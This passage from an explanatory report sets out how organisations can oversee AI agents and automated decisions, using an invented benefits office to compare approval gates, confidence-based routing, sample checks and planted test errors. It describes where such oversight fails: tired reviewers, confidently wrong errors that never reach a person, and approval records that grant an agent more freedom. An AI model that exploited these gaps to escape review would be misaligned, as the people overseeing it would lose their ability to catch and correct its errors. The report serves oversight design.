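To break this cycle, Mitchell and colleagues want developers to make agents easier to supervise. An agent could finish a self-contained piece of work and present all its changes together, so that the reviewer can see how they fit. Before an important step, it could offer several options instead of one proposal to accept or reject. The benefits agent might show the merged records, the new address and the letter on one screen, where an officer would be much more likely to notice that they concerned two people.

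Employers would also have a duty to give overseers breaks, rotate them between tasks, have them do some work without AI, and plant errors to find out when their attention slips. They would have to stop rewarding people for volume, and could not let someone who benefits from an agent's output approve it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge reviewers' performance.

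One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a plan. Another objection is that better explanations and records will be enough. They answer that no interface can make up for the fatigue of a reviewer who has been approving requests for hours, and that explanations can mislead.

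Their proposals draw on decades of research into automation, but nobody has tested the full set on people who oversee agents. The high rejection rate for plans offers some support for asking people about larger units of work. The low catch rate early in Anthropic's experiment suggests that rest and rotation will achieve little unless the requests become easier to judge.

The two camps partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues also want limits on what an agent may do without approval, and AWS would also keep people in charge of high-consequence decisions. They differ mainly over how much an organisation should invest in keeping its reviewers capable. If the benefits office expects its limits to prevent nearly all serious harm, it can invest less. If serious harm is possible within the limits, such as an agent wrongly refusing a claim, the office needs reviewers who can still recognise a mistake.

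### Approving only costly or irreversible actions

A middle course is to require approval only for costly or irreversible actions and to check a sample of the rest afterwards. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests letting agents read information freely, requiring one person's approval for low-risk changes, and setting stricter rules for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. An office could relax these rules further by letting the agent make low-risk changes without approval if they are easy to reverse.

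This could remove most requests. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. An AI made that estimate, and almost half the actions were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. A benefits office would probably have a larger share of irreversible actions. Suppose that 10 of an officer's 200 daily requests would refuse a claim, delete a document or send personal data outside the office. Glancing at all 200 for 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes. In the same time, the officer could spend 10 minutes on each of those 10.

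The approval request has to include enough of the agent's history for the reviewer to catch mistakes in previous steps. In the earlier example, sending the claimant's letter is the irreversible step, but the mistake was in the merger, so an officer who sees only the letter will approve it. AWS recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences, with the key facts first. If nobody answers in time, the system should normally block the action.

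Fixed rules should decide which actions need approval. If a language model decides after reading the same documents as the agent, the same text could mislead both. Standing permissions also need to be narrow. An officer might let the agent request payslips from one employer without asking each time, but permission to send any email would let it send letters and disclose information without review.

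Software teams already have a place for this kind of checkpoint. AWS describes letting a coding agent work in an isolated environment and requiring a person to approve its changes before they join the protected main version. The person reviews one finished change instead of dozens of edits. The benefits agent could likewise draft a whole claim, without contacting anyone or paying anything, until an officer or a fixed rule releases it.

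The office should sample whole claims rather than single actions. A reviewer who follows a claim from the first document to the payment can find a harmful combination of steps that a random sample of separate actions would probably miss. The office also needs to check soon enough to undo any harm it finds. It can restore a deleted file only while it has a backup, and a claimant may already have spent an overpayment.

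Over time, the office could move more types of action from prior approval to later checks. AWS suggests recording what the agent proposed, what the person decided and what happened afterwards, then relaxing approval for an operation once the record is good enough. The office should restore approval if the results get worse. It must base these choices on what happened to claimants, not on how often officers agreed with the agent. If it relied on agreement, officers who approved everything without reading it would give the agent a perfect record, and the agent would gain more freedom as a result.

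## Combining review of each decision with sample checks: a worked design

If an office has a person approve an agent's irreversible actions and checks a sample of the rest, it already combines review of each decision with sample checks. It can divide ordinary decisions the same way, but it has to choose which ones a person should see before they take effect.

### Five questions, in order

Kandikatla and Radeljić would choose by risk. A person would take part in each decision when the risk is high or medium, and would only monitor the system when it is low. That is a reasonable start, but some high-risk decisions are also ones that a reviewer cannot judge, and then the review adds little safety. The benefits office would do better to ask five questions:

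1. *Can the office undo the harm?* If not, somebody has to look before the decision takes effect.
2. *Does the law require a person in each case?* If it does, a sample is not enough.
3. *Can a reviewer tell right from wrong in the time available?* If not, the office has to give reviewers more time or better evidence, or stop relying on their review.
4. *How many decisions are there?* Multiplying the number by the minutes each one needs gives the staff required.
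5. *Are the feared errors isolated or systematic?* Someone has to look at the particular case to catch an isolated slip. A sample can reveal a fault that repeats, and the office can then fix it for everyone.

The answer to the third question depends partly on what information the reviewer has that the AI lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's advice as an independent opinion even though both used the same evidence, and so counts that evidence twice. If the overlap is large, in the model it is better to let either the person or the AI decide alone. An officer who only rereads the payslip the AI has read is close to this case. Phoning the employer would give the officer new evidence.

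The table applies the questions to four invented cases. Different details would change the answers.

| | Medicine: starting chemotherapy | Credit: a small loan | Welfare: a benefit claim | Content moderation: removing a post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Often not | Mostly | Partly; back pay does not reverse an eviction | Usually, by restoring the post |
| Does the law require a person? | Professional rules usually expect a doctor to decide | In the EU, unless an exception applies | In the EU, unless an exception applies | Usually not for each post |
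| Can a reviewer tell? | Often, with further tests | Partly; nobody yet knows who will repay | Usually, from the documents | Often for spam, less often for satire |
| How many decisions? | A few a day | Thousands a month | 10,000 a month | Perhaps millions a day |
| Which errors? | Both kinds | Mainly systematic, such as unequal treatment of groups | Both kinds | Mainly systematic, such as misreading slang |
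| Suitable scheme | A doctor reviews every decision | An officer reviews refusals, and a stratified sample compares groups | An officer reviews refusals, and a random sample covers awards | The AI decides, and people check samples and hear appeals |

### Letting the AI decide the clear cases

An office with too few reviewers can use selective routing, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method for setting the confidence cutoff and tests it on fact-checking.

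The method compares the AI's accuracy with people's accuracy at each level of the AI's confidence. Suppose the AI gives a statement a probability *x* of being true, and its probabilities are accurate on average. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. *V*(*x*) is how often people are right when they see that the AI's probability is *x*. The AI should decide wherever its accuracy is higher than *V*(*x*).

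To measure *V*(*x*), Agarwal and colleagues paid 1,501 people in the United States to judge 30 statements each, drawn from a database based on Wikipedia. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability for each statement and could look things up. When the probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they improved on the AI. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI. They erred mainly because they trusted their own information too much, and distrust of the AI played only a small part.

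A second group of participants then tried several arrangements:

| Who decides | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Selective routing did best, although its lead over the AI alone was only 1.6 percentage points. It also took people less time, about 20 seconds per statement averaged over all statements, compared with 45 when they decided every statement with the AI's help. Showing them the AI's probability in the uncertain cases made no clear difference.

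The gain shrinks as AI improves. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what the same people would add to GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model that judges 86.4% of the statements correctly with web access. The share of statements sent to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the advantage over the AI alone would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4. These participants were members of the public, and a benefits officer who knows the rules and can call the claimant might add more.

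Routing also needs a confidence score that helps identify likely errors. In Yorke's experiment, the default version of the system sent 36.0% of answers for review. The unflagged answers were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all answers, so the rule did direct reviewers towards errors. When the instructions told the same model to reason step by step first, the same cut-off flagged only 0.9% of answers, and the unflagged answers were hardly more accurate than the full set (68.7% against 68.5%). The software may have read the score at a point in the text before the model reached its final answer. An office that made this change to its instructions could unintentionally remove about a third of its cases from review.

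### Errors that never reach a person

Even a good score leaves a gap, because people never see the mistakes that the AI makes with confidence. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an AI agent judged 60 cases of possible fraud and got 39 right. The main rule sent a case to a person when the agent's answer contradicted one that a separate statistical model gave with fairly high confidence. Only two cases met the conditions, and both were errors. The rule therefore raised no false alarms, but the other 19 errors went through automatically, even though the researchers had designed the rule after seeing where the agent failed.

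An office can measure this gap by counting what share of the AI's errors come with high confidence, as *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) does for AI systems that grade other systems' answers. But the office needs to know the right answers in confident cases too. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes systems that learn when to ask for help using only the cases they have already sent to people. Such a system gets no correction where it is confidently wrong, so the office still needs to check a random sample of the cases the AI decides alone.

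Selective routing also changes the mix of cases reviewers see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that routing methods tend to send people disproportionately many cases of the rarer kind. They then had 226 people classify galaxy images, and those who received a lopsided mix were less accurate on the kind they saw most, possibly because a long run of the same answer made them doubt themselves. If officers see only proposed refusals, and most of these are right, the office should tell them roughly what share to expect to be right.

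### Three schemes for the benefits office

The benefits office can avoid depending on a confidence score by routing claims according to what the AI proposes. Officers would review every proposed refusal, where mistakes do the most harm, and let the AI grant the rest. Social Security Scotland similarly automates a decision only when the outcome favours the applicant, according to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*. For the Scottish Child Payment, a computer checks the criteria and makes the award if the applicant meets them, and otherwise hands the case off.

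The office could choose between three schemes:

- *Quick review*: officers spend 5 minutes on every claim before the decision takes effect.
- *Sample only*: the AI decides everything, and officers spend 30 minutes reassessing each of 300 random claims a month.
- *Mixture*: a named officer spends 15 minutes on every proposed refusal before it takes effect. The AI makes the awards, and other officers spend 30 minutes reassessing each of 300 random ones. Planted errors test both groups.

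The comparison depends on the following assumptions, none of which comes from a real benefits office:

- The AI proposes 2,000 refusals and 8,000 awards a month. Of these, 80 refusals and 120 awards are wrong.
- Officers catch 20% of errors in 5 minutes, 50% in 15 minutes and 75% in 30 minutes.
- They also challenge 1% of correct recommendations. A second officer settles every challenge correctly in 15 minutes.
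- The mixture includes 50 test cases a month, 40 among the refusals and 10 in the sample. Preparing and reviewing them takes 40 hours.
- A new fault makes another 100 decisions a month wrong. The office recognises it after catching three errors with the same cause, which officers record in a shared list. Cases and checks are spread evenly over 21 working days.

| Each month | Quick review | Sample only | Mixture |
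|---|---|---|---|
| First reviews | 833 hours | 150 hours | 650 hours |
| Test cases | none | none | 40 hours |
| Settling challenges | 35 hours | 2 hours | 16 hours |
| **Total time** | **868 hours** | **152 hours** | **706 hours** |
| Wrong refusals corrected (of 80) | 16 | 2 | 40 |
| Wrong awards corrected (of 120) | 24 | 3 | 3 |
| **All errors corrected (of 200)** | **40** | **5** | **43** |
| Average time to notice a new fault in refusals | 3 working days | 28 working days | 1 working day |
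| Average time to notice a new fault in awards | 3 working days | 28 working days | 22 working days |

The mixture corrects about as many errors as quick review and takes 162 fewer hours. It corrects more wrong refusals (40 instead of 16) but leaves almost all the wrong awards in place, and a new fault in awards goes unnoticed for about a month. Some of the wrong awards will be too low, which hurts claimants much as a refusal does, so the checkers need to look at the amount as well as the entitlement.

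Sampling alone needs only about one officer but corrects very little.

The quick review finds a new fault in three days only because its officers, about six in all, share a list of causes. Without the list, each officer would take nearly four weeks, on average, to see three errors from the same fault.

### What would reverse the ranking

The result depends most on the share of errors an officer can catch in five minutes. If that share were 22% instead of 20%, quick review would correct slightly more errors in total than the mixture. At 40%, quick review would correct 80 errors, including 32 wrong refusals. The office would then prefer the mixture only if it wanted to save the hours, or if it considered a wrong refusal at least 5.6 times as bad as a wrong award.

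Five minutes may be enough for a narrow check. Chohlas-Wood cites a US state where experienced caseworkers took less than five minutes to check only the income in a food-assistance case, and about 7.5 minutes to check other parts as well. Before choosing a scheme, the office could plant errors in a few hundred claims and measure what its own officers catch in 5 minutes and in 15.

The mixture also relies on refusals containing more than their share of the errors. If only 40 of the 200 errors were wrong refusals, the mixture would correct about 25 errors in total, and quick review would correct 40. The mixture would still correct more of the wrong refusals (20 instead of 8).

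Sampling alone looks much better if most errors have a common cause. If half of the 200 errors come from one fault that the supplier can repair, the repair prevents 100 wrong decisions a month, more than either of the larger schemes corrects. All three schemes would eventually find the fault, but sampling would take less than a quarter of the staff time. If the errors are isolated, there is no shared fault to repair, and sampling continues to correct five a month.

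The office could also justify reviewing more of the awards. Lijo proposes that an organisation should stop reviewing a type of case only after about 3/*q* checks in a row without an error, where *q* is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. At the 0.85% in Lijo's earlier example, that is about 350 checks. Awards that are wrong 1.5% of the time would almost certainly fail this test. The office could look for simpler types of award that pass, such as renewals with unchanged income, and have officers review the types that fail.

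### Checking the checkers

A mixed scheme can appear sound even when nobody carries out the sample check properly. German tax offices use a computer filter to pick out risky returns, and can assess the others without an official reading them. Since a 2016 reform, the law has also required officials to examine a random selection of returns in full, so that the authorities can tell whether the filter works.

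The audit court of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate examined 488 of these randomly selected assessments. It found defects in 60% of them, including cases where officials had not established the facts properly (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung*, 2020). Officials had checked the randomly selected returns no more thoroughly than those for which the computer had listed particular points to examine. National working groups were relying mainly on results from random selections to improve the filter. The state's tax administration replied that it had since trained its staff and that most of the cases predated the training.

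The benefits office could make the same mistake if it told its checkers only to be thorough. They need written instructions on which documents to obtain, and protected time to obtain them. The ten test cases a month would show over time whether checkers find what they should. Because checkers do not see the AI's recommendation, each test case is a file with a known answer and a detail that tends to cause the AI to make an error, such as an old payslip placed in front of a new one.

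Planted errors among the refusals also help the office estimate how many real errors its officers miss. If officers catch 20 of 40 planted errors and correct 40 real wrong refusals, there were probably about 80 real wrong refusals in total. With so few planted errors, though, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 60 to 115.

### Who answers for what

In the combined design, each refusal letter names the officer who reviewed the claim. That officer is accountable for how they reviewed it, as long as they had the full 15 minutes. With 2,000 refusals a month, the office needs between three and four officers for these reviews alone.

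The senior manager who decided to let the AI make the awards is responsible for its error rate, for both refusals and awards. Canada's federal government also assigns responsibility at a senior level. Under the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme, or another named senior official, must complete and publish an assessment of an automated system's impact before it goes into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires officials to update that assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

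The head of the checking team should have the power to stop the system, and should not report to a manager with targets for speed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a process can include a reviewer who arrives too late or has no authority to stop it. If a sample reaches the agreed number of errors, automatic awards should halt without debate. Any officer should also be able to hold a single claim and report a suspected fault.

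Stopping is realistic only if the office knows what it will do next. Reviewing 8,000 awards a month at 15 minutes each would take 2,000 hours, which would require nearly 14 more officers. The office could instead go back to an earlier version of the software or make provisional payments while it investigates.

If the office refuses a claim, the claimant should be able to demand the reasons, see the documents behind them, add new evidence and get a fresh decision from a different officer. Someone who receives an automatic award should be able to ask for a person to check the amount. Data protection law already guarantees parts of this for solely automated decisions. Yorke notes that the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions and a way to complain to the authorities.

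When the office finds a systematic fault, it should also write to everyone affected, including people who never complained.
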